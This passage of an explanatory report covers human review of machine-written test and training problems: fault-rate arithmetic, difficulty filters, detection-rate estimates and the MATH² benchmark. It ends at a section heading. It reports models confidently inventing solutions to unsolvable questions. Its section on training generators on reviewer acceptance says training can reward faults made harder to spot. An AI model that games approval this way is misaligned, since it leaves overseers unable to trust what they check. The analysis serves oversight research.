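# Human checking of machine-generated problems, and what happens when the problems outgrow the checkers

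## What a human final check has to catch, and how to count what it misses

A language model is a program that produces text. Developers measure and improve language models by giving them problems, such as answering a physics question, repairing a bug or writing a database query. A benchmark is a fixed collection of problems for measuring models. In training, developers use problems for reinforcement learning, which rewards correct responses so that the model produces similar ones more often. In both cases, each problem needs a stored reference answer and a grader, which is a program or model that compares responses with that answer.

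Language models now write many of these problems, and developers often rely on a person to confirm that each one is sound before using it. Human checking can fall short if a model writes problems faster than people can read them, or writes problems that none of the available checkers can solve. The limits of human checking depend on a few quantities that can be defined exactly and, with some difficulty, estimated.

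### How a problem reaches the reviewer

Usually, a model writes a problem and an answer, automatic filters discard some of the candidates, and a person reviews the rest. The final human check is the last review by a person before a problem enters a test or a training set.

*KnowVis* (2026), which concerns image generators' knowledge of the world, uses a loop to filter prompts before people see them. One model writes candidate prompts, a separate model reviews them, and each rejected prompt goes into the next round of writing with the reason for its rejection. Once the pool is full, people screen and rewrite the prompts. In *QuArch* (2025), a set of questions on computer architecture, a model answers yes or no to whether an expert would need more context and whether exactly one option is correct. People then verify the questions that pass. Such filters remove faults that the filtering model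 can recognise. If people tend to overlook the same faults as the model, the final check will catch a smaller share of the faults that remain than it would have caught in the raw output.

Many pipelines also have a difficulty filter, which keeps only problems that a given model fails or solves only some of the time. *AutoCodeBench* (2025) uses a fairly modest code model to attempt each programming problem ten times and removes those it solves every time, about a quarter of the Python problems. *HeurekaBench* (2026), a test for AI research assistants, discards multiple-choice questions that two strong models both answer correctly. People then check the rest for invented content, duplicates and findings that the underlying study never validated.

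A reviewer who passes a problem vouches for four things:

- The problem is well-posed: it is consistent, gives all the needed information and has the one answer it asks for.
- The reference answer is right.
- The difficulty is as intended, with no leaked hint or shortcut that hands the answer over.
- The grader accepts correct answers, in whatever form they arrive.

The last of these is easy to forget because it concerns a program outside the problem. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) had physicists sort responses that physics benchmarks had marked wrong into errors of the model, of the grader and of the benchmark itself. Most were not the model's errors. One problem asks for the tension in a rope that holds three balls of weight P together while a fourth rests on top. The reference answer is √6·P/18, and a model gave the equal expression P/(3√6).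 The grader gave no credit because it compared the two expressions by how much editing would turn one into the other. Under the study's rule, a missing assumption counts against the benchmark if a solver needs it to determine the intended answer and cannot infer it unambiguously from the text.

In coding problems, tests serve as the reference answer. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a test that relies on a private method and a private flag that the bug description never mentions, so a programmer could fix the bug correctly and still fail the test.

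A problem counts as faulty if it is not well-posed or its reference answer is wrong. Bad graders and misjudged difficulty should be counted separately, since a grader can often be replaced without changing the problem.

### When checking is easier than solving

Checking machine-written problems is part of the wider question of scalable oversight, the study of how to supervise AI systems on tasks where they may outperform their supervisors. The term has shifted a little in meaning. According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), Amodei and colleagues used it in 2016 for the problem of making good use of limited human oversight. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022), Bowman, Hyun and colleagues used it for supervising systems that may be better than people at most of the relevant skills. A reviewer of machine-written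 problems can run short of both time, the concern of the older definition, and ability, the concern of the newer one. Neither shortage has a settled remedy. *Comprehension Audits* found no documented case of a frontier laboratory using scalable oversight protocols in production, and no literature on stretching human oversight over large volumes of AI output. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cautions that the best-known proposals, such as having capable systems debate each other, might not scale to superhuman systems.

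People hope that humans can check machine-generated problems because checking an answer is often easier than finding it. A standard example is 3-SAT, one of the tasks used in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022). The solver gets a long list of clauses, each of which says that at least one of three statements must hold ("a is true, or f is false, or e is true"), and has to choose true or false for every letter so that all the clauses hold at once. Finding such a choice can take an enormous search, but checking one takes a single pass down the list, and one broken clause is enough to refute it. Computer scientists generally believe that no method can solve problems of this type about as fast as a solution can be checked, which is the unproven conjecture that P ≠ NP.

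*Hard2Verify* (2025) provides mild evidence that models show the same asymmetry. Three models wrote solutions to hard mathematics problems and then judged their own solutions step by step, with human annotators as the standard. Each model judged a larger share of steps correctly than it had written correctly. A model that approved every step would have scored the same on both counts, so only the margin between the two shares counts as evidence.

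There are also reasons to doubt that the asymmetry carries over. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) points out that when a question has many correct answers, producing one may be easier than judging an arbitrary one, much as it is easier to hit a dartboard than to say exactly where its edge runs. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) observes that "verifying is easier" results compare solving a problem with judging a solution against a given standard, but writing that standard is also generation. This matters for the final human check because the reference answer is the standard, and the reviewer has to decide whether it should be.

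So it depends on the problem, and on who is looking at it. Three situations are worth keeping apart.

Some answers are quick to check. A solver has to search for the prime factors of 8,051, but a reviewer can check the answer "83 and 97" by multiplying. In cases like this, the reviewer can be much weaker than the solver and still almost never misjudge the answer.

Other answers have no such test, so the reviewer must re-solve the problem. If a question asks how many ways there are to tile a certain floor and the stored answer is 2,356, the reviewer can't tell from the number alone whether it is right. A worked solution helps, since reading an argument is usually less work than inventing it, but a reviewer who follows someone else's steps may miss a gap in them.

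For some problems, the reviewer has no test and could not find the answer in any reasonable time. The reviewer can still notice a missing figure, contradictory conditions or an answer in the wrong units, but a wrong answer that looks right will get through. This reviewer is in much the same position as the people in Bowman and colleagues' experiment, who worked on hard questions with an unreliable AI assistant and are described as having "no straightforward way to be certain" that their decisions were correct.

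A quick test may also cover only part of what the reviewer certifies. If a problem asks for the smallest number with some property, checking that the stored answer has the property may take a second, but showing that no smaller number has it can require the whole solution. The same tends to be true of claims that an answer is the largest or the only one, and a reviewer who certifies that a problem "has the one answer it asks for" is making such a claim.

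Problems strain the human check when they are hard for the human, regardless of how strong the generator is. A problem too hard for the model that wrote it may still be easy for its reviewer. A specialist may know the relevant result by heart, or the question may concern a diagram that people read at a glance and the model misreads. A model can also multiply two large primes to set a factoring problem that it could never have solved itself, and anyone with a computer can confirm the answer at once.

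### The residual fault rate

Let p be the share of candidate problems that are faulty before review. Let d be the detection rate, the share of faulty problems that the review catches, and let f be the share of sound problems that the reviewer wrongly rejects. Of all candidates, a share p(1 − d) is faulty and gets through, and a share (1 − p)(1 − f) is sound and gets through. The residual fault rate r, the share of faulty problems among those that passed, is therefore

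r = p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

Two invented examples, with f = 0 for simplicity, show how r behaves. If 40% of the candidates are faulty and the reviewer catches 90% of the faults, then out of 100 candidates 4 faulty and 60 sound ones pass, and r is 4/64, about 6%. If 60% are faulty and the reviewer catches half, 30 faulty and 40 sound ones pass, and r is 30/70, about 43%. The generator's fault rate is 1.5 times as high in the second case, but the faulty share of the accepted set is about seven times as high.

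| Faulty before review (invented) | Reviewer catches 50% | Reviewer catches 70% | Reviewer catches 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 11% | 7% | 2% |
| 40% | 25% | 17% | 6% |
| 60% | 43% | 31% | 13% |

Review multiplies the odds that a candidate is faulty, p/(1 − p), by (1 − d)/(1 − f). A reviewer who rejects problems at random has d = f and leaves the odds unchanged, however many they reject. A reviewer with a high d and a high f throws away sound problems and also leaves r slightly higher than it would be with the same d and a lower f. In the first example, rejecting a fifth of the sound problems raises r from about 6% to about 8%.

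The same formula gives the detection rate a reviewer needs. To get the residual rate down to 5% with f = 0, a reviewer has to catch a little over half of the faulty problems when 10% of the pool is faulty, 92% when 40% is faulty, and between 96 and 97% when 60% is faulty. As problems get harder, the generator will probably make more mistakes, which raises the required detection rate, and the reviewer will probably catch a smaller share of them.

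### What a difficulty filter does to the pool

The difficulty filter is meant to prevent a benchmark that every model solves completely. But a model can fail a problem either because the problem is hard or because the reference answer is wrong, and the filter treats both cases alike.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 5% of problems are faulty, and that a model solves 90% of the sound ones and never matches a wrong reference answer. Out of 1,000 problems, it fails all 50 faulty ones and 95 of the 950 sound ones, so about 34% of the 145 problems it fails are faulty. A weaker model that solves only half of the sound problems fails 525, of which about 10% are faulty. For a model that solves 99% of the sound problems, the share is about 84%. If only the problems a model fails are kept, a better model leaves a larger share of faulty ones because it solves more of the sound ones.

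A final check can repair the damage, but only if it catches most of the faults. If a reviewer who catches 90% of faults checks those 145 failures, 5 faulty and 95 sound problems pass. That leaves a fault rate of 5%, the same as before filtering. Without the filter, the same reviewer would have reduced the rate to about 0.5%. Reviewing before filtering gives the same result, because each step multiplies the odds that a problem is faulty by a fixed factor. But it takes 1,000 reviews instead of 145, so pipelines that filter first have a good reason to do so.

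Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, measured this effect on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs whose 50,000 validation images people have since relabelled twice. These are not machine-written problems, but the same mechanism applies. Under the stricter of two definitions of failure, an image survives only if all 66 image classifiers get it wrong. 1,892 images survive, and 61% of those with a clear verdict have a wrong label, against 11.1% in the whole set. When only one older classifier has to fail, about a quarter of the images survive and 28% of them are mislabelled. Guo gives a formula in which the error rate among survivors equals the error rate of the whole set, times the share of wrongly labelled items that survive, divided by the share of all items that survive. In the invented example above, that is 5% × 1/0.145, or 34%. Only 11% of the images that all 66 classifiers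 got wrong were what a benchmark builder hopes to find, a correctly labelled picture of a single object in which no model named anything actually present.

Guo's figures on two published benchmarks give mixed evidence on whether people can remove wrong labels after a filter has run. The ImageNet-Hard team removed 2,280 images with debatable labels after filtering, but according to the later relabelling, 32% of the remaining ImageNet pictures still had no correct label. For ImageNet-A, annotators selected clear pictures of single objects after the filter, and a blind check by one annotator found about 10% wrong labels, no more than in ImageNet at large. The manual selection probably helped, but it is hard to say how much because the filter also let the model choose among only 200 of the 1,000 classes. Guo finds that filters restricted in this way let fewer images through without raising the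 share of wrong labels among them.

Zhang and colleagues found the same pattern in SWE-Gym, a training set of software repairs taken from real projects. Of the tasks that their base model never solved in eight attempts, 74% had a test that rejects correct repairs, compared with 20% of the tasks it sometimes solved. Two AI models made these judgments, and a judgment counted only if an alternative repair failed the test when it was run. Labels from human annotators in other work show a similar contrast, 61% against 21%.

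The base model solved the repaired tasks about two more times in eight attempts, on average, once their descriptions included the missing requirement. On one task, adding a single sentence raised the number of successes from zero to seven.

The arithmetic depends on a model never matching a wrong reference answer. But the filtering model can match one if it shares the generator's mistakes, as it may well do if the two are the same model. Dropping solved problems then also removes these shared mistakes, whereas keeping problems that are solved some of the time retains them.

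A hard item is not necessarily a faulty one. *Principled Data Selection for Alignment* (2025) examined records of which of two responses people preferred, and reversed the labels on the 40% of examples that were most difficult for a model. Training on these examples hurt performance just as it had before the reversal, so the paper concludes that wrong labels were not the main cause. But reversing all the labels in a group can help only if more than half of them were wrong, so the difficult examples could still have contained more wrong labels than the rest.

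A list of questions that every model got wrong is a good place for a reviewer to start, if used with some care. *From Small to Large* (2026) reports 107 medical questions that all twelve tested models missed. One refers to a figure that the dataset lacks. On another, every model chose the same answer, but the key gave a different one. Such agreement suggests a defect, because models would be more likely to give varied answers to a question that was merely hard, but no clinician ruled on these cases. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) describes the full procedure on statistics exams, in which questions that at most one model answered correctly were compared with the original papers. Two keys, both in a high-school exam, were wrong. The other questions in this group were difficult, depended on an image, or referred to another question.

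### Estimating the detection rate

A reviewer's log isn't enough to work out d, because it lists only the faults the reviewer found. There are two common ways to estimate d.

One way to estimate d, the share of faults a reviewer catches, is to plant faults. For example, someone alters 20 reference answers in a batch of problems, and the reviewer checks the batch without knowing which ones were altered. If the reviewer flags 14 of the 20, d is about 70%. In *Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models to Control Software Inspections*, Briand, El Emam and colleagues trace the idea in software engineering to a 1972 report by H. Mills. Saunders and colleagues did something similar with text, having people write deliberately misleading summaries with a known flaw for others to find.

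The weakness is that planted faults may be easier to find than natural ones, an objection that Briand and colleagues credit to J. Musa. A changed sign is crude compared with a subtle misreading backed by a page of coherent argument. Suppose 40% of candidates are faulty. If planted faults suggest d = 0.9 but the true rate for natural faults is 0.6, the residual rate is 21%, while the developer believes it is 6%. Planting faults found in earlier audits is more realistic, but it leaves out any that those audits missed.

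The other way is to have two people review the same problems independently and compare their lists. Suppose one finds 20 faults, the other finds 15, and 10 appear on both lists. The first reviewer caught 10 of the second reviewer's 15 faults, which suggests a detection rate of about two thirds. If 20 faults are two thirds of the total, the total is 30. Together the two found 25, which leaves an estimated 5 that both missed. If the reviewers find a and b faults, with c in common, the estimated total is ab/c. *Probabilities in Proofreading* (Polya, 1976) derives this formula for two proofreaders of one book. According to *Estimating Omissions from Searches* (Webster and Kemp, 2012), Petersen devised the method in 1896 to count fish migrating into the Limfjord, and Lincoln arrived at it independently in 1930 for waterfowl.

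Polya called it an essential assumption that the two readers' chances of noticing a misprint are independent. This assumption is doubtful for hard problems. If there are 30 further faults that neither reviewer has the knowledge to see, the reviewers still find 20 and 15 faults, with 10 in common, and the estimated total is still 30, but the true total is 60. The first reviewer then appears to have caught two thirds of the faults when the true share is one third.

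This happens even when blind spots are only partial. Suppose there are 50 glaring faults and 50 subtle ones, and each reviewer has a 90% chance of catching each glaring fault and a 10% chance of catching each subtle one. On average, each reviewer finds 50 faults, and 41 appear on both lists (40.5 glaring and 0.5 subtle). These figures give an estimated total of 2,500/41, or about 61, when the true total is 100. When the same faults are easy for both reviewers to find, the overlap c is larger than it would be if their findings were independent. Because the estimate divides by c, the estimated total is then too low and the estimated detection rate too high.

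Briand and colleagues tested the method with software professionals at NASA, who inspected requirements documents with known defects. The method consistently underestimated the number of defects, and with fewer than four inspectors no variant was accurate enough to use. With four or five, the variants that allow some defects to be harder to find than others had a typical error of 5 to 16%. Getting four independent experts to check every batch of research-level problems would be hard. Two are still useful if the resulting estimate is treated as a lower bound on the number of faults.

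A developer can also estimate the rate of remaining faults by giving a random sample of accepted problems to a better reviewer, or to the same one with far more time. Developers rarely do this on an adequate scale. *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* (2023) found that only 18% of publications with human annotation reported an error rate, and recommends inspecting at least 500 items, or the whole set if it is smaller. If the reviewer finds five faults in a sample of 100, the true rate could plausibly be from about 2 to 11%. Finding 25 in a sample of 500 narrows that range to about 3 to 7%.

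The share of faulty problems, p, can be estimated even if the second review is imperfect. If the review flags a share d of the faulty problems and a share f of the sound ones, then the share it flags overall is q = pd + (1 − p)f, which gives p = (q − f)/(d − f). *SALUS* (2026) applies this correction to automated audits of benchmarks for writing database queries, with d and f measured on samples of 200 tasks that people had labelled by hand. It estimates that about 37% of the tasks in one benchmark, BIRD, were faulty after the benchmark team's own review. Any faults the labellers missed cause errors in d and f, and therefore in the estimate.

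### What a review costs

Reviewer hours per accepted problem are the hours per review divided by the share accepted. In *SkillGenBench* (2026), people inspected 678 machine-generated tasks that had already passed automatic checks and kept 187, or 27.6%, so each accepted task took 3.6 reviews on average. If each review took two hours, a figure assumed for illustration, each accepted task would take a little over seven hours of expert time.

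Counting reviews per accepted problem can make a careless reviewer look efficient. In the earlier example, where 40% of candidates are faulty and d = 0.9, the reviewer accepts 64% of candidates and does about 1.6 reviews per accepted problem. With 60% faulty and d = 0.5, the reviewer accepts 70% and does only 1.4 reviews per accepted problem, but nearly half of the accepted problems are faulty. Counting reviews per sound accepted problem corrects this, giving 1.7 in the first case and 2.5 in the second. The time per review also varies. Multiplying two primes to check a factorization takes seconds, however long it took to find them, but once a reviewer has to re-solve each problem, review time grows with the problem's difficulty, and the expert spends that time on rejected candidates too.

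## MATH²: questions written by language models and corrected by people

School mathematics suits a final human check because reviewers can solve most of the questions themselves and can usually find a wrong answer with a few lines of working. Shah, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Assisted Generation of Difficult Math Questions*, built MATH², a benchmark of school mathematics questions that language models wrote and people then checked and corrected. Public sources of hard questions were running out, and models had trained on so many imitations of existing benchmarks that high scores were hard to interpret. The group had also noticed that leading models sometimes wrote interesting and sound questions that they could not solve themselves.

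### From pairs of skills to questions

The pipeline starts from MATH, an older benchmark of school competition problems in seven topics, such as geometry and number theory. A model labelled the problems with the 114 skills they require. The group dropped a few trivial skills, such as basic arithmetic, and then paired the rest at random, taking one skill from prealgebra or algebra and the other from any part of MATH. A question that combines perimeters with prime numbers, for example, is unlikely to resemble a textbook problem.

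For each pair, a model such as GPT-4 Turbo goes through five steps:

1. It judges whether the two skills are really different, and drops the pair if they are not.
2. It writes a question that needs both skills, with a brief solution. The prompt includes three solved examples of each skill and two conversations in which a person criticises a model's draft questions.
3. It attempts a solution in a "defeatist" spirit. The prompt warns that the question may be flawed and tells the model to stop and explain as soon as it meets missing information, a contradiction, an ambiguity or an unmanageable calculation.
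4. It judges the question and the attempted solution against seven criteria. The question must ask for a single result, have one exact answer, need both skills, be clear and complete, be computable by hand, describe a consistent situation and be grammatical. The model gives four verdicts and the majority decides.
5. It solves the surviving questions again, four times over, and the most common answer becomes the provisional reference answer. If all four answers differ, the question is dropped.

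The last step removes a question only if the model's attempts all give different answers. If the model makes the same mistake in two attempts out of four, a wrong answer can reach the reviewers.

People then check each question and solution, correct any errors, and make the question harder or less tedious where they can. In the batches counted in Shah and colleagues' revised paper, last updated in February 2025, GPT-4 Turbo wrote 5,115 questions. It rejected 1,958 at the validation step and gave four different answers to another 748. About 46% remained. Reviewers went through 813 questions from four models and accepted 210, or one in 3.9, close to the 3.6 reviews per accepted task in *SkillGenBench*. After making any helpful changes, they rated each question as good, a bit too easy or wrong. The published figures combine the last two groups, so they do not show how many of the 603 rejected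 questions were faulty. The group put the cost of running the models at no more than $3,919, excluding the reviewers' time.

### What the reviewers changed

The first release of MATH² had 180 questions. Reviewers changed the question in 41 cases and the solution in 62. They changed at least one of the two in 79 cases and left the other 101, or 56%, as the model wrote them.

These totals imply that 41 + 62 − 79 = 24 items had both the question and the solution changed, but the caption of the same table gives 20. The description of the edits fits 24 better. Of the 41 question edits, three only made the wording clearer, 24 changed the answer by altering up to three words, and 14 were substantial. Each of the 24 small edits must have needed a new solution. Those edits account for all 24 items, so either none of the 14 substantial edits needed a new solution or the counts are imprecise.

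| | First release | Revised release |
|---|---|---|
| Items | 180 | 210 |
| Question changed | 41 | 59 |
| Solution changed | 62 | 97 |
| At least one changed | 79 | 130 |
| Both changed (by subtraction) | 24 | 26 |
| Neither changed | 101 | 80 |

The revised caption also has an error, giving 130 out of 210 as 69.1% instead of 61.9%. The share of items that reviewers left unchanged fell from 56% in the first release to 38% in the second, so people did more of the work in the second.

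The number of wrong answers that reviewers found is harder to determine. In the first release, they changed the solution but not the question in 38 cases, or 27% of the questions whose wording they left alone. In the revised release, they did so in 71 cases, or 47%. Some of these changes only improved the explanation, so the percentages are upper limits on the wrong answers found. They also exclude any wrong answers the reviewers missed. If all 38 cases in the first release were errors and the reviewers caught 90% of such errors, about 4 more remain in the set, and if they caught 70%, about 16 remain, or 9% of the set.

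Reviewers made many edits for reasons other than correcting faults. One model generated a question about the sum of the smallest and largest prime divisors of 15⁴ + 16⁴. Solvers could easily resort to brute calculation, so the reviewer changed the question to the sum of the two smallest prime divisors of 23¹⁷ + 17¹⁷. Because the exponent is odd, 23 + 17 = 40 divides the sum, so 2 and 5 do too. The sum leaves remainder 1 on division by 3, which rules out 3, and the answer is 2 + 5 = 7. A person who sees the trick can solve this in a minute, while a model that tries to multiply everything out by hand will probably make a mistake. A short program could easily solve either version.

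Such edits made the questions harder for models. GPT-4 Turbo solved 30% of the questions that reviewers had reworded and 58% of the others, while GPT-4 Omni solved 50% and 65%. The group's project page, *AI-Assisted Generation of Difficult Questions*, adds that the reworded questions are harder than even the top difficulty level of MATH. Some of the gap could come from mistakes in the reference answers. Untouched questions often keep an answer that a model produced, and another model may make the same mistakes and be marked correct. Models are less likely to repeat the mistakes of the people who answered the reworded questions.

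### Checking a question by hand

One of the generated questions asks for the smallest positive integer k such that k³ − k is divisible by both 9 and 10 and the digits of k add up to a prime number. The human team had never seen a question like it and found that powerful models struggled with it. Suppose the stored answer is 89. A reviewer can test 89 in seconds, since k³ − k = (k − 1)k(k + 1) = 88 × 89 × 90, which is divisible by 90, and 8 + 9 = 17 is prime. But the reviewer also has to check that no smaller number works.

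Exactly one of the three consecutive numbers k − 1, k and k + 1 is a multiple of 3. For the product to be divisible by 9, that one must be a multiple of 9, so k leaves remainder 0, 1 or 8 when divided by 9. A number and the sum of its digits leave the same remainder when divided by 9, so the digit sum must be one of 1, 8, 9, 10, 17, 18, 19 and so on. The first prime in this list is 17. No one-digit number has digit sum 17, and the only two-digit numbers that do are 89 and 98, so the smallest k is 89.

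The short derivation makes a search unnecessary, but a reviewer who failed to find it could still try every number up to 89 by computer. Few research questions can be settled by trying every case.

An equally short argument is often enough to expose a faulty question at this level. Shah and colleagues give the example of a rectangle with area 360, with one side from the sequence 5, 12, 19, 26, ... and the other from 10, 13, 16, 19, .... Every number in the second sequence is one more than a multiple of 3, and the only divisors of 360 in it are 10 and 40. The first side would then have to be 36 or 9, but neither is in its sequence, so no such rectangle exists. Another question places a square with side 8 inside a quarter-circle of radius 8, where it cannot fit. A third, about a streetlight, omits the slopes needed to find its height. The most common failure was milder. The question hardly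 used one of its two skills, so it was too easy.

The most troublesome failure for a reviewer is the invented solution. One question sets x = sin θ and asks for the angles at which x⁴ − x² − 12 = 0. The equation factors as (x² − 4)(x² + 3) = 0, so x would have to be 2 or −2. Since a sine always lies between −1 and 1, the question has no solution. The model found ±2, argued that the closest possible values were ±1, and gave the angles for those. Invented solutions were very common in the brief solutions that models wrote along with their questions, so the pipeline discards those brief solutions and solves each question afresh. A few invented solutions still appeared in the final set.

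Anyone who has taken trigonometry will question "the closest possible values". But the model wrote that step in the same confident prose as the correct steps around it, so a reviewer who did not know the range of the sine would have had no reason to object. An unsolvable question ought to produce a solution that breaks down, and reviewers might rely on that signal, but invented solutions remove it.

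The model's own validation was a weak safeguard against this. In the appendix's example of a full five-step run, the question defines aₙ = (n³ + 2n² + n)/(n² + 1) and asks for the units digit of the product of the first 2,023 terms. The second term is 18/5, so the product of the first two is already 7.2. The full product isn't a whole number either, because its denominator includes the prime 54² + 1 = 2,917, which cannot cancel when no factor of the numerator exceeds 2,024. The attempted solution in step 3 gave 6, by reasoning about the "units digits" of fractions. In the validation step, the model called the question logically sound and passed it, and its final solution gave 0.

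Another printed example comes from an earlier version of the validation prompt. The problem is to find the probability that the product of four dice rolls is divisible by 36, and the model approved a solution with the answer 61/2386. Four dice have 1,296 equally likely outcomes, so the denominator of the probability, in lowest terms, must divide 1,296, and 2,386 does not. The correct probability is 391/1,296, more than ten times as large. Shah and colleagues print the example to show a different failure, that the model checked for the wrong pair of skills. They conclude that the pipeline does not completely eliminate any of these failures and that people still have to check.

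### Accuracy on MATH² is close to the square of accuracy on MATH

All the tested models score lower on MATH² than on MATH. A model that answers a fraction X of MATH questions correctly gets close to X² of the MATH² questions right. The figures below are for five models on the revised release, with the squares calculated from the MATH column.

| Model | MATH | Square of MATH score | MATH² |
|---|---|---|---|
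| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 81.9% | 67.1% | 64.8% |
| GPT-4 Omni | 77.5% | 60.1% | 60.3% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 72.0% | 51.8% | 49.5% |
| DeepSeek-Math 7B | 41.0% | 16.8% | 14.8% |
| Mixtral 8×7B | 27.2% | 7.4% | 7.6% |

Shah and colleagues offer a simple explanation that they call heuristic. Suppose a model applies skill i correctly with probability sᵢ. A MATH question needs one skill, so the model's score on MATH, X, is the average of the sᵢ. A MATH² question needs two, so if the model's successes on them are independent, it answers correctly with probability sᵢsⱼ. Over pairs drawn independently at random, the average of sᵢsⱼ is X². Shah and colleagues take the fit as a sign that the questions require two distinct skills. They also checked that the chosen skills were not simply the hard ones. On a subset of MATH with the same mix of skills as MATH², models scored slightly higher than on MATH as a whole.

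Wrong reference answers would lower scores too, but they alone cannot explain why weak models lose a far larger part of their score than strong ones do. If a share w of the reference answers is wrong and no model ever matches a wrong one, every model's score shrinks by the same factor, 1 − w. For GPT-4 Omni to fall from 77.5% to 60.3% this way, 22% of the answers would have to be wrong. Mixtral would then score about 21% on MATH², but it scored 7.6%.

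A smaller share of wrong reference answers could easily go undetected, though. If 10% are wrong (w = 10%), the prediction for GPT-4 Omni on two-skill questions is 54% instead of 60%, but with only 210 questions, a score near 60% is uncertain by six or seven points either way. For Mixtral, the two predictions differ by less than one point. Some models also depart from the square by more than these differences, with one small reasoning model about 10 points above it. The relation is decent evidence that the questions combine skills, but it is little evidence about whether one reference answer in ten is wrong.

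The best model, o1-preview, matched the reference answer on 71% to 86% of the questions, depending on which model had written them. If it never matched a wrong reference answer, then at most about 14% to 29% of the reference answers could be wrong, depending on the group. The share could be higher if o1-preview sometimes gave the same wrong answer as the reference.

The low scores are also partly due to selection. Reviewers discarded questions that were too easy, sometimes after seeing how leading models handled them, and often favoured those that models got wrong. Reviewers were therefore filtering for difficulty as well as making the final check, and this filtering has the same tendency to favour faulty questions.

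As a second test of quality, the group put MATH² questions into prompts as worked examples and measured whether models then did better on MATH. Llama 3.1 70B scored 53.0% with a standard set of examples and 60.2% with MATH² questions. GPT-4 Omni gained only 1.5 points, and it did slightly better with ordinary MATH problems chosen by skill. An example can help by showing a relevant method even if its answer is wrong, so this test is also a weak check on correctness.

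### The suggestion about scalable oversight

Shah and colleagues suggest that their method might become a component of scalable oversight. Their results give this some support. The models contributed combinations that the reviewers had not thought of, and the models' failed solutions often contained enough correct ideas for a person to complete them quickly. Many of the edits that changed an answer took three words or fewer. The resulting questions were harder for models than the benchmark they came from, and people did not have to invent most of the material.

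But the reviewers could solve the questions, unlike the people in Bowman and colleagues' experiment, who could not confirm an answer. The oversight problem that the MATH² group describes is how experts can test a model on high-school or first-year mathematics when it has already trained on every available exam. MATH² eases this shortage of fresh questions.

The group also did not measure how many faults the reviewers missed. They report no planted faults or comparison of independent reviews that could be used to estimate a detection rate. They also give no review times, so it is hard to say how much human effort the models saved. A more informative experiment would have an expert identify the faulty questions first, then give the same candidate questions, with the models' solutions and some help from a model, to people who could not solve them alone. If these reviewers caught nearly as many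 faults as the expert, that would be some evidence that the method can scale. The sine example suggests that they would miss at least some.

### Automating the check

The group considers human verification expensive and proposes two ways to need less of it. One is to automate validation, for example by having a model translate a question into code or formal mathematics that a computer can run or check. The other is to train the generator on the questions that pass human review.

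Shen, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *Let's Verify Math Questions Step by Step*, tried to automate validation using models that read ordinary text. Their program, MathQ-Verify, first checks for stray instructions and leaked answers, then for errors of language and formatting. Next it splits the question into single conditions and tests each one, which catches errors such as a square plot of land with an area of −325 square metres. It then checks whether the conditions contradict each other and, finally, whether they are enough to answer the question. The group tested it on 2,147 machine-generated questions, 848 of which human annotators had labelled as faulty.

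When DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro both had to approve a question, the program reached about 90% precision and 63% recall. Recall here is the share of sound questions it kept, not the detection rate. The program approved 815 of the 1,299 sound questions and 95 of the 848 faulty ones, which reduced the share of faulty questions from 39.5% to 10.4%. In the terms used for human reviewers, d is 89% and f is 37%. The 90% precision depends on the share of faulty questions in the starting pool. If that share were 60%, the same filter would leave 21% faulty questions, by the formula for the residual fault rate.

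The detection rate also slightly overstates how well the method finds mathematical faults, because 262 of the 848 faults are stray instructions or language errors, which take no mathematics to spot. The final stage, which checks for missing information and comes closest to requiring a solution, helped least. When Shen and colleagues removed it from a version that ran on a single model, precision fell by 1.4 points, but the combined measure of precision and recall rose slightly.

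Adding more models as checkers helps only to a limited extent, because they miss many of the same faults. DeepSeek-R1 alone approved 137 faulty questions, and the published counts imply that Gemini approved 166. If their errors had been independent, both models would have approved about 27 of the same faulty questions, but they both approved 95. Requiring five models to agree cut the number of approved faulty questions to 54, but kept only half of the sound ones.

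MathQ-Verify checks the question but not the reference answer. In MATH², reviewers changed solutions more often than questions, so a filter like this would leave much of their work undone.

*VeriMath* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) keeps human review and measures how far it differs from automated review. The pipeline generated exam questions for the final year of school in Vietnam, using 4,555 existing questions that teachers had labelled by format and difficulty as models of style. A verifier checks each draft for correctness, consistency and fit with the curriculum, and the generator uses the verifier's report to revise any draft that fails. In each run, the verifier eventually accepted a draft for 47 of 50 requested items. Teachers who reviewed drafts blind, under a strict standard of readiness for use, accepted at most 56.8%.

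The teachers mostly found the mathematics accurate, so the gap also reflects formatting problems, invalid statements and solutions that skip steps. Nguyen and colleagues treat every draft as a candidate for a teacher to accept or reject. When a generator revises a draft until a fixed verifier accepts it, as in their repair loop, the revision may fix the fault or may leave it in a form the verifier no longer detects.

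### Training the generator on what reviewers accept

Shah and colleagues' second proposal, to train the generator on accepted questions, has the same hazard when the reviewers are human. The training might gradually improve quality, as they expect. But a generator can raise its acceptance rate either by writing fewer faulty questions or by making the faults harder to see, and acceptance rewards both equally.

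In the earlier example with 40% faulty candidates and a reviewer who catches 90% of the faults, the reviewer accepts 64% of candidates, about 6% of them faulty. If training raises the acceptance rate to 80% and the reviewer still catches 90% of faults, the generator's fault rate must have fallen to about 22%, and fewer than 3% of accepted questions are faulty. But the reviewer would record the same acceptance rate if the generator's fault rate were still 40% and its faults had become subtle enough that the reviewer caught only half of them. In that case, 25% of the accepted questions would be faulty.

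None of this requires intent on the generator's part. Training reinforces whatever the accepted questions have in common, and a fluent solution that skips over a gap can help a faulty question get accepted. In other tasks, training on human approval has similarly made models more convincing without making them right more often. Preferring questions that models fail makes the problem worse, because a question with a wrong reference answer looks difficult.

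Reviewers at this level could still resist to some extent, because they can solve a question before reading the model's solution. A developer could also have a better reviewer audit a random sample after each round of training, and base the reward on the audit's result.

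## Research-level problems assembled by AI agents and sampled by experts

The reviewers of MATH² could settle most doubts about a question by solving it, but reviewers of open research problems can't, because nobody has solved them. There are also far more problems to review. *ResearchMath-14K* (Son, Yi and colleagues, 2026) contains 14,056 research-level problems for training language models, and people reviewed about 1% of them.

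### How agents built ResearchMath-14K

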